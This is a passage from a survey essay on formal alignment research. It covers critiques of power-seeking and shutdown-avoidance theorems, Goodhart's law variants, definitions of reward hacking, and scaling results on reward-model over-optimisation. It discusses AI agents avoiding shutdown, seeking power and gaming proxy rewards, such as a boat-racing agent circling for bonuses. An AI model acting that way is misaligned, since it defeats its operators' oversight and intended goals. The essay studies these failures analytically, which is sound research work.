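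This objection succeeds against anyone who cites the theorems as direct evidence of catastrophe. It is less damaging to a more modest use of them, because an operator who can't switch a system off has a serious problem even if the system has no hostile aims towards humanity. Avoiding shutdown is also the behaviour that corrigibility researchers try to prevent.

Three of the other objections concern how little the theorems assume about agents and the people who build them. Thorstad calls the first the *wise fool* problem. The argument requires agents clever enough to overcome humanity, but the theorems model them as simple reinforcement learners that can't consider the reasons against doing so. The second, *designer neutrality*, is that the theorems count possible reward functions as though nobody had chosen among them. The third, *amorality*, is that the models lack moral understanding or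 motivation. Thorstad's example is someone who can help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most rearrangements of a decent person's values would favour harming her, but that is no reason to expect a decent person to harm her.

The remaining objection, *threat durability*, is that designers might easily remove the danger. They could replace shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a relabelled copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and the theorem implies that most rearrangements favour going there. If agents really would go there, the designers have an easy solution. If agents would instead see that the sheep-counting states are much the same, then counting states doesn't predict behaviour, and the argument about shutdown fails too.

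Turner had already taken the second position when he replied to Ofer about the action log, and that reply relied on something outside the theorem. But the position doesn't show that agents would accept shutdown. If every state in Dreamland is worth the same, entering it is like shutting down, and an agent that could reach several different outcomes elsewhere would still avoid Dreamland under most rearrangements.

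Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, keeps the objections about premise shifting and threat durability and combines much of the rest into a new objection. He argues that an agent acts on the values it has, so facts about rearrangements of those values are "motivationally inert". They would matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of those rearrangements instead. Thorstad thinks this implausible for an intelligent system that can learn values from a reasonable, if imperfect, training environment, though he admits the question is hard to assess in a model that doesn't include training.

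As evidence, he asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up research on a cure for cancer, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. This shows that a badly specified instruction need not lead a model to propose a monstrous plan in conversation, but it is much weaker evidence about what a more capable system would do when acting on its own.

### What follows from random goals

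Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, asks what we could predict about a rational agent if its desires were chosen at random. He finds that the agent would have a bias towards choices that leave less up to chance, preserve its present desires, and give it more choices later. By "bias" he means only that the agent is more likely than chance to choose that way. Thorstad sums up the lesson as "nothing from nothing", since strong conclusions about power need substantive assumptions about what agents want and how people train them.

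According to Gallow, random desires don't make it more likely than not that an agent will promote its own survival, acquire resources or improve its thinking. A critic objected that his models contain no actions that correspond to acquiring resources or improving oneself. If so, the models can't show that agents with random desires would not favour such actions. Gallow's result is more useful as a warning about what remains unproved than as evidence that agents will be harmless.

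Even the bias towards keeping one's desires gives an agent no reason to avoid shutdown because, as Gallow explained in an online discussion, an agent that dies has not changed its desires. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a 2025 paper by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a third philosopher, rejects the claim that rational agents will tend to preserve their goals. Its central argument is that an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby fail to pursue a goal it has, because it no longer has that goal. This challenges part of Omohundro's original argument but not Turner's theorems, which hold the reward function fixed.

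Other philosophers have questioned Bostrom's informal thesis. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that it needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that an AI might want power without wanting it enough to destroy humanity, just as states seek power without destroying all their rivals.

### Averaging and trained agents

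Defenders begin their reply to the objection about rearrangements by saying that the parameter belongs to the training process. Turner and Tadepalli treat retargetability as a property of that process and power-seeking as a property of the policy it produces. On this reading, their theorem compares the many policies that one process would produce under different rewards, rather than averaging over the possible moods of a single agent. A critic in an online exchange concluded that the theorem shows only what would happen if somebody picked an agent from this collection, and a defender accepted the point about Turner's own work. Both thought that a later theorem came closer to addressing what a particular agent would do.

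In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Krakovna and Kramar define the *training-compatible goal set* as all the goals consistent with the rewards the agent received in training. They assume that the agent learns one of these goals and is then put in a new situation where it can shut down or avoid shutdown. They prove, under some simplifying assumptions, that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown.

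To see why this helps, suppose that training never took an agent near shutdown or three particular rooms. The training rewards then don't determine how much it values these four outcomes. As before, 18 of the 24 ways of arranging four different values rank at least one room above shutdown. But these arrangements are now goals the agent could have learned from its training, so they are relevant to its behaviour.

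Thorstad has a reply to this too, although he makes it about language models in general. He expects a system trained on a very wide range of situations to have fewer gaps in its goals, and to fill them more sensibly, than a simple agent that plays one game. If he is right, the values an agent gives to unfamiliar outcomes can't vary as freely as the counting argument requires. Krakovna and Kramar's theorem doesn't settle this, because it assumes that the agent learns a goal from the whole compatible set.

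### Tarsney on ranking power

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to capture what is right in Bostrom's thesis without assuming a Markov decision process or any particular kind of reward. His agent maximises expected utility in a decision tree, a diagram of successive choices and chance events leading to final outcomes. Its goals are random, meaning that every rearrangement of its utilities is equally likely, no assignment of utilities is ruled out, and it cares about something.

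Tarsney understands power as the range of *lotteries*, or probability distributions over outcomes, that an agent can bring about. He gives four ways a position X can offer more power than a position Y, and works out how often a random agent would choose X.

| What X offers | How often a random agent chooses X |
|---|---|
| Every lottery in Y, and more | More than half the time |
| Lotteries that extend those in Y in every direction | Almost always |
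| A relabelled copy of the lotteries in Y, and more | At least half the time |
| Lotteries that extend a relabelled copy of those in Y in every direction | More than half the time |

Extra money might expand the set of lotteries available to an agent in every direction. Suppose there are three outcomes, and the agent can give any one of them a probability of 0.5 and the others 0.25 each. With more money, it could give its favourite a probability of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each. Unless it is indifferent between all three, it is better off with the money.

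Gallow had warned that some definitions of power make it a tautology that power is useful. Tarsney grants that his first results are elementary but thinks they still matter, since they imply that an agent may accept some sacrifice or risk to gain power. He also derives the value of survival from them. A surviving agent could do nothing, which would have roughly the same effect on the world as its death, so survival gives it access to every lottery that death does and usually more.

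Gallow reaches a different result about survival partly because he allows an agent to have desires about its own existence. An agent that wants to be dead can't get what it wants by surviving and doing nothing. Tarsney's assumption seems reasonable for an AI system whose goals concern paperclips or cancer research, but it is an assumption about goals, which his method was meant to avoid.

Tarsney's most important negative result is that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will tend to choose. Suppose that in position X an agent can rule out one of three outcomes, leaving the other two equally likely. In position Y it can give one outcome a probability of 0.6 and the others 0.2 each. An agent that is easy to please, valuing two outcomes at 1 and the third at 0, prefers X because it can rule out the worst outcome, which gives it an expected value of 1 instead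 of 0.8. An agent that is hard to please, valuing one outcome at 1 and the others at 0, prefers Y because it has a better chance of the best outcome, with an expected value of 0.6 instead of 0.5. Without knowing which kind of agent is more common, we can't say which position offers more of the power that agents want.

The ranking is most useful near the top. *Absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is at least as good as any other position for every agent of this kind, and coming close to it is nearly as good. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence is a better guide to the behaviour of an AI with a good chance of near-total control than to that of one with many rivals, for which seeking power is risky and uses up resources.

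Tarsney also separates having power from depriving others of it. If friends ordering pizza will all accept whatever toppings anyone suggests, each has absolute power over the order. Power becomes a contest when people want different things and won't defer to one another. Tarsney leaves open when seeking power would require an agent to disempower others, so his paper doesn't close the gap that Thorstad calls premise shifting.

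### The four tests

Retargetability easily passes the test of origin, since it came from studying a proof. Krakovna and Kramar introduced their set of compatible goals to address a worry about which goals a trained agent would have, not because a proof forced them to.

The need test gives a mixed result. A theorem that doesn't assume optimal agents needs some condition like retargetability, and the chosen condition fits the proof closely. Whether the theorem is useful depends on whether the condition holds for systems people build. POWER does worse on this test than it did before, because the 2022 theorem doesn't need it.

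Later work has so far reused the swapping argument more than either definition. Krakovna and Kramar build on the earlier theorems, and Tarsney uses the same kind of permutation in a different setting. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override, cites the retargetability theorem as support, noting that the theorem concerns tendencies across possible objectives and not facts about any fixed agent. The paper leaves open whether current trained systems represent shutdown as a cost. Citing a theorem correctly is useful, but it is a weaker kind of reuse than using its concept in another proof.

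Critics and defenders disagree most about the subject test. The original question was whether capable AI systems will seek power over people. Thorstad thinks the theorems replace power over people with the ability to achieve one's goals, and replace what agents will do with what most rearranged agents would do. Defenders can answer that Bostrom's thesis was always about what to expect when we know little about an agent's goals. Tarsney defends only this part of the argument, and says the step to catastrophe also requires that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals and that designers can't reliably train bad ones out.

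Thorstad is right about the meaning of "power", and Tarsney's pizza example supports the same point. Whether power-seeking is the default depends largely on how closely real training resembles a random choice of goals, and none of the theorems is meant to establish that resemblance. Turner has suggested investigating part of this question by training agents in simulated environments under many reward functions and checking whether swapping the rewards redirects the agents. If it often doesn't, the theorem would still be true, but it wouldn't apply to those training methods.

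## Turning Goodhart's law into theorems, 1975–2022

Unlike corrigibility and power-seeking, which began as ideas about machines, Goodhart's law began as a footnote about British banks. Its meaning had shifted before anyone tried to prove anything about it.

### From a footnote to a maxim

Goodhart joined the Bank of England in 1968 and soon had to find out whether national income and interest rates could predict how much money people would hold. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, recalls that his estimates showed a fairly stable relationship for both a narrow measure of money and a broad one that included interest-bearing deposits. The Bank used this result as one argument for dropping its direct limits on bank lending in 1971, reasoning that if the demand for money was stable, interest rates alone could control how much money people held.

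Broad money then grew far faster in 1972 and 1973 than the relationship allowed. Goodhart attributes much of this to the new regime, which encouraged banks to compete for large deposits. They raised interest rates so far that some borrowers could arguably profit by borrowing money and redepositing it. The narrow measure remained predictable. Similar relationships broke down in most developed countries at about this time, and the worst failure almost always involved the measure the central bank had chosen to watch.

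Goodhart turned this observation into a joke for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. According to a bibliography from the Reserve Bank of Australia, which held the conference, the first reference to the law is in his paper on British monetary management. In its usual wording, a statistical regularity tends to collapse "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In a first-person account reposted online as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls it a throwaway line based on limited observation. He contrasts it with the economist Robert Lucas's critique of policy models, which had a theory behind it. Lucas argued that people change their behaviour when policy changes, so relationships estimated under the old policy stop holding. Goodhart thinks his law is somewhat more general, because officials who set a target may also change their own behaviour, or overlook manipulation, to claim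 success.

Others took Goodhart's joke seriously and reworded it. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces the law from Goodhart through the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin's 1996 reformulation to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, whose 1997 version, about measures and targets, is the popular one. Goodhart's version was about a relationship between two quantities, such as money and income, while Strathern's is about the worth of a single measure, so it also applies to exam results. Lakatos would have called this concept stretching, although no proof or counterexample prompted it.

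### Four mechanisms

By the time alignment researchers took up Goodhart's law, it covered several different failures. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separated four of them, expanding an earlier list by Garrabrant. It defines a Goodhart effect as optimisation causing the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. In its model, a regulator who can't observe the goal G allows only states of the world in which the proxy M reaches some threshold.

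In the *regressional* variant, the proxy is the goal plus random error, so selecting high scores also selects high errors. Suppose the proxy is M = G + X, where the goal G and the error X are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. If someone scores 4, the expected value of G is 2, because G and X have the same distribution and so on average each accounts for half of the score. If the error had a variance of 3, the expected value would be only 1, because G would supply a quarter of the total variance.

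A score of 6 in the original example implies an expected value of 3, so the highest scorer is still the best choice. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this as the easiest variant to beat, since anyone who knows how noisy the proxy is can use Bayes's rule to mark the scores down. Manheim and Garrabrant call the effect unavoidable, because any inexact measure drifts away from the goal at the extremes. Both claims can hold because we can predict the gap without being able to remove it. But the conclusion that the highest scorer is the best choice depends on the normal distribution. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that when extreme errors are common enough, the highest scores can go with lower values of the goal.

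In the *extremal* variant, optimisation pushes the world into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. One cause is an oversimplified model. Suppose x kilograms of fertiliser raise a crop's yield by x − x²/100. On plots that received up to 5 kilograms, x is a good proxy because it predicts the gain to within 0.25. But the gain peaks at 50 kilograms and falls to zero at 100. The other cause is that the world works differently beyond some point. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is wind speed, which depends on height in one way near the ground and in another above the atmosphere's boundary layer.

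The *causal* variant arises when the regulator intervenes instead of selecting. A good model of wind speeds may show where to build windmills, but many windmills will slow the wind and invalidate the model. This can happen even if the regulator understood the system correctly beforehand. In the simplest case, a teacher who wants pupils to learn raises their marks by altering the mark book.

The *adversarial* variant involves other agents with goals of their own. A supplier who knows that a buyer will take whichever product scores highest on a test can choose to enter only products that score high and are cheap to make, so the buyer's selection serves the supplier. The regulator can also create the problem by offering an incentive. According to a story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the reward.

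Manheim and Garrabrant admit that their categories do not match what Goodhart and others originally discussed. The regressional variant is the furthest away. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the original law doesn't seem to be about this variant, and that any natural definition that included it would be very broad. In the normal example, the correlation between score and goal falls from about 0.71 in the whole population to about 0.27 among people who score above 4, but the rule "expect half the score" is exactly right in both groups. The regularity that a forecaster would rely on therefore survives the selection, which supports the objection.

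Goodhart's own case is closest to the causal variant, because the Bank's change of rules altered the relationship, though the banks' response was partly adversarial. The taxonomy is still useful because the variants need different remedies. Marking down the scores corrects for regressional error but does not stop people from gaming the measure, as the cobra breeders did.

### A definition of hackability

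The taxonomy contains simple models but no theorem about when a proxy is safe. Skalse, Howe and colleagues looked for one in reinforcement learning in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). Reward hacking occurs when optimising an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor results on the true reward, the one the designers care about. In a well-known example, an agent in a boat-racing game went in circles collecting bonuses instead of following the course.

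They wanted to know when it is safe to optimise a proxy, and began with the simpler question of when doing so *could* make things worse. They assumed nothing about the route that training takes from one policy to the next, because researchers understand that process poorly. Write J(π) for the expected return of a policy π. A true reward and a proxy are *hackable*, relative to a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

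J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

A proxy reward and a true reward are *hackable* if some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. Otherwise they are *unhackable*, even if one ranks two policies equally and the other doesn't.

Their first example is a household robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, with a true reward of 1 for each room cleaned. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable as long as the robot can't act at random. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, even though cleaning those two is worth twice as much.

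Ignoring fine distinctions is no more reliable. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts each as 1 is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because it scores the attic and bedroom together, worth 2.5, above the kitchen alone. Skalse and colleagues found no simple rule for what a designer may leave out. Even for this robot, the only general test they offer is to check that the proxy and the true values never rank two sets of rooms in opposite orders.

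### Why almost every proxy fails

The examples change if the robot can choose at random, as many learning algorithms do. Suppose an agent chooses once among three actions, with true returns of 0, 1 and 2 and proxy returns of 0, 1 and 1. The proxy never reverses the order of two actions, though it ties the second and third. But a policy that takes the third action with probability 0.6 and the first with probability 0.4 has a true return of 1.2 and a proxy return of 0.6, so it is better than the second action by the true return and worse by the proxy.

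| Policy | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|
| Always the first action | 0 | 0 |
| Always the second action | 1 | 1 |
| Always the third action | 2 | 1 |
| Third with probability 0.6, first with 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

The proxy is hackable because switching from the mixed policy to always taking the second action raises an agent's proxy return from 0.6 to 1 but lowers its true return from 1.2 to 1.

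A drawing shows that the problem is not specific to these numbers. Each policy is a point in a triangle whose corners are the three actions, and an action becomes more probable as the point nears its corner. The true return is 1 along the line from the second corner to the midpoint of the opposite side, where the agent chooses the first and third actions with equal probability. The proxy return is 1 along the side that joins the second and third corners. Each return's other values lie along lines parallel to the one where it equals 1.

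These two sets of lines run in different directions, so from any point inside the triangle, some small step raises one return and lowers the other. A proxy avoids this only if its lines coincide with those of the true return and rise in the same direction, or if it gives every policy the same return. In the first case it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, and in the second it leaves nothing to optimise.

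The same argument works in any finite Markov decision process. Each pair of a state and an action has a *visit count*, the expected discounted number of times the agent takes that action in that state. The agent's expected return is the sum, over all pairs, of the pair's reward times its visit count. The return is therefore linear in the visit counts, so policies with the same return lie on a flat surface, just as they lie on a line in the triangle.

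The proof needs an extra step because blending two policies' action probabilities doesn't blend their visit counts. In a corridor, for example, an agent that picks left or right once and keeps going behaves differently from one that tosses a coin at every step. Skalse and colleagues show that if a policy can vary slightly in every direction, so can its visit counts, which is enough for the argument about crossing surfaces.

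"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" (2022) proves a theorem about any set of policies that contains an *open set*, meaning that some policy in the set can vary slightly in every direction without leaving the set. If two reward functions are unhackable on such a set and neither is constant, they rank all its policies identically. The set of all stochastic policies qualifies, so over that set no proxy that differs usefully from the true reward is safe. According to the abstract, one of the rewards must be constant, but this overlooks the harmless case of a proxy with the same ranking, such as the true reward doubled.

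### Restricting the policies

The theorem still applies when foolish policies that no trained agent would follow are excluded. Skalse and colleagues considered two restricted sets: policies whose return is close to the best possible, and policies that nearly always take one particular action in each state. The theorem covers both because each contains an open set. In the three-action example, taking the third action with probability 0.95 and the first with probability 0.05 gives a true return of 1.9 and a proxy return of 0.95. This policy is nearly deterministic and its proxy return is nearly the best possible, yet the true reward and the proxy rank it and the policy of always taking the second action in opposite orders.

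They then turned to finite sets of policies, such as the set of all deterministic policies. If at least two policies in the set have different visit counts, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. One can be found by gradually changing the true reward into its opposite, without passing through a reward that makes all policies equal. Along the way, the ranking of two policies must reverse, and they tie before it does. The reward at the first change in the ranking is unhackable. In the three-action example, lowering the third action's reward from 2 to 1 ties it with the second action and gives the proxy 0, 1, 1.

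A proxy can also be unhackable on an infinite set of policies if the set is thin enough. For example, the same proxy remains unhackable if the agent may take the first action or mix the second and third in any proportions, but may not mix the first with either of the others.

Skalse and colleagues also defined a *simplification*, a proxy that may turn a strict preference into a tie but may not break a tie or reverse a preference. This fits the intuition that a good proxy is a coarser version of the true reward. If the policies in a finite set all have different true returns, there is always a simplification that doesn't make all policies equal. There may not be one if the true reward already contains ties. For example, if three deterministic choices are worth 0, 1 and 1, the only tie left to add makes all three equal. Skalse and colleagues call their general condition somewhat opaque. It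 compares the number of independent ways the tied policies differ with the variety of the whole set.

Skalse and colleagues do not cite Lakatos, but several of these moves match the responses to a counterexample that he described. They did not bar the mixed policy as a monster, as a defender of safe coarse proxies might by insisting that real agents don't toss coins. Keeping only good or nearly deterministic policies is the kind of restriction an exception-barrer would try, and the proof shows why it fails. The later restriction to finite sets looks similar, but it came from the proof, which requires one feature that finite sets lack. This is not lemma-incorporation in the usual sense, because the aim, as with Thornley's shutdown theorems, was to find conditions under which the theorem does not apply.

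### What the strictness means

Unhackability requires the proxy and the true reward to agree on every pair of policies, much as uniform convergence requires a single N to work for every x. Many useful series converge uniformly, but hardly any useful proxy is unhackable over all stochastic policies, so the condition can't help a designer choose between proxies.

The definition also doesn't distinguish mild failures from severe ones. Suppose three actions have true returns of 0, 1 and 2. A proxy that assigns them 0, 1 and 1 is hackable, and so is one that assigns them 2, 1 and 0. An agent that fully optimises the first proxy gets a true return of at least 1, while an agent that fully optimises the second always takes the worst action. Hackability doesn't measure how much an agent would lose or how likely training is to move it from one policy of a conflicting pair to the other.

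Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", mainly because it is symmetric. Swapping the proxy and the true reward doesn't change whether they are hackable, so a policy with a low proxy return and a high true return counts against the proxy. This mismatch is often harmless. A robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to find a way to solve climate change, so it doesn't matter if its reward function undervalues doing so. They suggest ignoring conflicts that reduce the true return by less than some amount, or weighting conflicts by how likely training is to encounter them. Later definitions compare a policy with a reference policy instead.

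Pan and colleagues built proxies by hand and found reward hacking in five of nine settings. The definition of hackability can't explain why the other four showed none, because it counts practically every imperfect proxy as hackable over stochastic policies.

Skalse and colleagues nevertheless conclude that learned reward functions are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". The claim that they are hackable follows from the theorem, as long as a learned reward is never a perfect copy of the ranking people want. The claim that they cannot be safely optimized is too strong if "safely" has its ordinary meaning, because the theorem establishes only that some harmful change exists. Elsewhere they are more careful and write that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. Their advice to use learned rewards for training in a controlled setting and validate the resulting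 policy before deployment is sensible even without the theorem.

### How the definitions fare

Manheim and Garrabrant based their definitions on sorting examples, and Skalse and colleagues wrote down a natural reading of "optimising the proxy could make things worse". No failed proof forced any of these definitions. The only concept that clearly came out of a proof is the open set in the theorem's hypothesis, which marks how far the argument applies.

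The regressional result needs no new concept either, since statisticians knew about regression to the mean long before Goodhart. The case for hackability as a new concept is stronger, because nobody could have proved that leaving details out of a reward is unsafe in general without defining hackability exactly. Designers might reasonably have hoped that such omissions were safe. As with the 2015 conditions on corrigibility, the most valuable result is negative.

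The four variants are used more widely than most definitions in alignment research, though more as vocabulary than as steps in proofs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses them to interpret experiments on reward models, networks trained to score a language model's answers. If informative answers tend to be long, for example, a reward model may learn to reward length, and optimising against it will produce longer answers that are no better. The paper treats this as the causal variant, and sets the adversarial one aside because the models were too weak to manipulate the reward model.

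Goodhart described a relationship that held until somebody relied on it, and neither formal result is quite about that. In the regressional example, the relationship never fails. The definition of hackability does not mention any earlier relationship or the amount of optimisation pressure, so a proxy can be hackable before anyone has optimised it. Skalse and colleagues have a good reason for this, since a designer about to train an agent needs to know in advance whether the proxy can mislead the agent. Their definition addresses that question, but the answer is nearly always yes.

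## Revised definitions of reward hacking and over-optimisation, 2022–2026

Under the 2022 definition, a proxy is hackable if some change of policy could raise the proxy return and lower the true one. Almost every imperfect proxy meets this condition and so counts as unsafe. Someone who has to train a system on an imperfect proxy also needs to know how far training can go before the true return falls, and how badly it then falls. Later work has mostly addressed these questions, redefining the failure several times.

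### Measuring the decline

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured the decline for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters to predict the gold model's judgements of pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

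They optimised either by reinforcement learning or by *best-of-n* sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. They measured the amount of optimisation by the *KL divergence* between the new answers and the old. This is the average of log(P/Q) over the new answers, where P is an answer's new probability and Q its old one. For best-of-n it is roughly log n − 1, or 5.9 for n = 1,000. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score closely followed these formulas:

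- d(α − βd) for best-of-n
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

Gao and colleagues fitted the constants α and β to the data. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the gain from best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5, which means choosing from about 1,400 answers, and falls to zero at d = 5. They chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and then tested it successfully up to 60,000.

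Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they held up better under optimisation. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A penalty on KL divergence, which developers often add to stop a model from drifting, had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier.

Independent, normally distributed noise only slows the rise in the gold score, as in the regressional variant, so it can't explain the fall. Gao and colleagues attributed most of the fall to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data.

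*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studies how much training data an optimiser needs, and defines over-optimisation as the regime in which raising the proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward. In its theoretical model, each possible answer has a normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ, and a dataset of M comparisons covers at most 2M answers. An answer that was never compared has an expected reward equal to the average, so an optimiser can gain only by choosing among the compared answers. The best of N normal draws is about σ√(2 log N) above average. A KL divergence of K also limits the gain to σ√(2K), so the gain grows roughly as the square root of K or log M, whichever is smaller.

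The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, and the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million only doubles log M, which raises the achievable gain by about 40%. Using a larger K without over-optimising therefore requires exponentially more data.

### Heavy and light tails

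These measurements describe the fall but not which kinds of error cause it. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) found that whether the proxy's errors cause the fall depends on how often they are extreme. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x as x grows, and *light-tailed* otherwise.

Let V be an answer's true value and X the proxy's error, so the proxy score is X + V. Kwa and colleagues model strong optimisation as keeping only answers that score at least t, for larger and larger t. They assume that X and V are independent and that V has a finite average. They then prove two results:

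- If X is heavy-tailed, and V's tail is sufficiently lighter, the average V of the answers kept tends to the average V of all answers.
- If X has a tail that shrinks faster than any exponential, and V has no upper limit, the average V of the answers kept grows without limit.

Both results need slightly stronger conditions than the plain definitions of the two kinds of tail. Comparing an answer worth 1 with an answer worth 0 helps show why the results hold. The better answer passes if its error exceeds t − 1, and the other passes if its error exceeds t. The table shows how many times more likely the better answer is to pass.

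| Error | t = 5 | t = 10 | t = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, P(X > x) = 1/x³ | 1.95 | 1.37 | 1.17 |
| Exponential, P(X > x) = e⁻ˣ | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 110 | 15,000 | 300 million |

If the error follows a power law, which is heavy-tailed, the advantage of being better disappears as t rises, so the answers that pass are eventually no better than a random sample. With normal error, the advantage keeps growing. Exponential error falls between the two. Theorem 1 of *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, shows that in this case a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 improves up to a point, after which further selection has no effect on it.

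A KL penalty doesn't solve the problem of heavy tails. Suppose a language model's proxy scores follow the power law in the table, so that one answer in a billion scores above 1,000. If a new model gives such answers one time in a thousand and otherwise behaves as before, its average score rises by about 1.5, but the KL divergence is only about 0.013. If the scores were normal with standard deviation 1, the same rise would require a divergence of at least 1.1. Kwa and colleagues prove that, with a heavy-tailed score, the average can rise by any amount with an arbitrarily small divergence. When the true value is light-tailed, its average hardly changes at such a small divergence, so almost all of the rise in the score is error.

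This shows that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues also found that the scores of two open reward models were consistent with light tails. When they searched for extreme scores in one of the models, the highest-scoring token sequence they found was so unlikely that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35, and doing so would raise the average score by less than 0.03.

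### When errors depend on quality

Gold scores fell in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, although the reward models' light tails should have prevented this. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors are not independent of quality. Exploiting a fault in the proxy may itself make an answer worse.

Kwa and colleagues give an example in which dependence breaks the second theorem. V is normal with standard deviation 1. The error is normal with standard deviation 2 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every value of V, but very high scores nearly all come from answers with V between −1 and 1, because only those have any error. The average V of the answers kept therefore can't grow without limit. They say it tends to 0. By the reasoning in the table it should instead approach 1, since answers with higher V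 in that range pass far more often, but the theorem fails either way.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang found a worse case. The error has zero mean and the same variance at every value of the goal, but its tail is thicker when the goal is lower. The highest proxy scores then come mostly from terrible options, and the expected goal falls without limit as selection gets stronger. They also simulated a content recommender that underestimates how addictive its content is, drawing 100,000 settings of the algorithm at random. The proxy and the goal had a correlation of 0.8, but the setting that scored highest on the proxy scored 986 on the goal, compared with 56,539 for the best setting.

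El-Mhamdi and Hoang had defined Goodhart's law by the correlation between proxy and goal among the top scorers. They called the law *weak* if this correlation is near zero and *strong* if it is negative. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped independence from the general model and changed these definitions to take account of what happens to the goal itself:

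- *no Goodhart*: the correlation stays positive and the goal approaches its maximum
- *benign*: the correlation tends to zero but the goal still approaches its maximum
- *weak*: the goal's expected value stays below some level short of its maximum
- *strong*: the goal's expected value falls to its minimum

If goal and error are jointly normal, and the goal varies more than the error, the result is benign whatever the correlation between them. Their heavy-tailed example uses a goal that is always positive and an error that tends to be large when the goal is small. Among options whose error exceeds ten times its minimum, the average goal is 1/100 if the error's density shrinks like 1/x³, and 1/10,000 if it shrinks like 1/x⁵. Surprisingly, a lighter tail makes the goal fall faster, because large errors are rarer and an option needs a smaller goal to have one. Without independence, the rule that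 heavier tails are worse no longer holds in general.

### When to stop

Results about tails concern selection without limit, but training can stop at any point. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues used geometry to work out when it should stop. Like the hackability theorem, their argument relies on the fact that a policy's return is linear in its visit counts. The possible visit counts form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function has a direction in which its return rises fastest.

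When a system is trained on a proxy reward, its true return rises at first if the angle between the proxy and true rewards is less than 90°. The true return may start to fall when training reaches a face and has to turn. Similarly, a walker who wants to go north but follows a compass that points north-east makes progress north at first. If she meets a wall that runs slightly south of east, following it still takes her further north-east, but she now loses ground to the north.

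Suppose the designers know that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. Karwowski and colleagues prove that they should stop optimising when the proxy gained per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the gain from moving straight in the proxy's direction. For the walker, θ is 45°, so the threshold is 0.71. If the wall runs 20° south of east, it is 65° away from the compass direction, and each step along it gains cos 65° = 0.42. This is below the threshold, so she should stop.

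They tested the rule on 30,400 combinations of small environments and proxies, with proxies ranging from nearly the true reward to a random one. Without the rule, the true return ended below its peak in 19.3% of cases, a figure that depends on the mix of proxies and isn't an estimate for real training. With the rule, this never happened, but average losses ranged from 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment, because the rule stops training as soon as *any* true reward within the angle could fall. The rule offers no protection if the designers underestimate the angle.

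### Hacking relative to a reference policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, objected that the hackability theorem leaves the 2022 definition too strict to be useful. They wanted a definition that separates reasonable proxies from rewards unrelated to the goal and specifies how bad the result must be to count as hacking. They met both requirements by comparing policies with a *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving or a chatbot before reinforcement learning.

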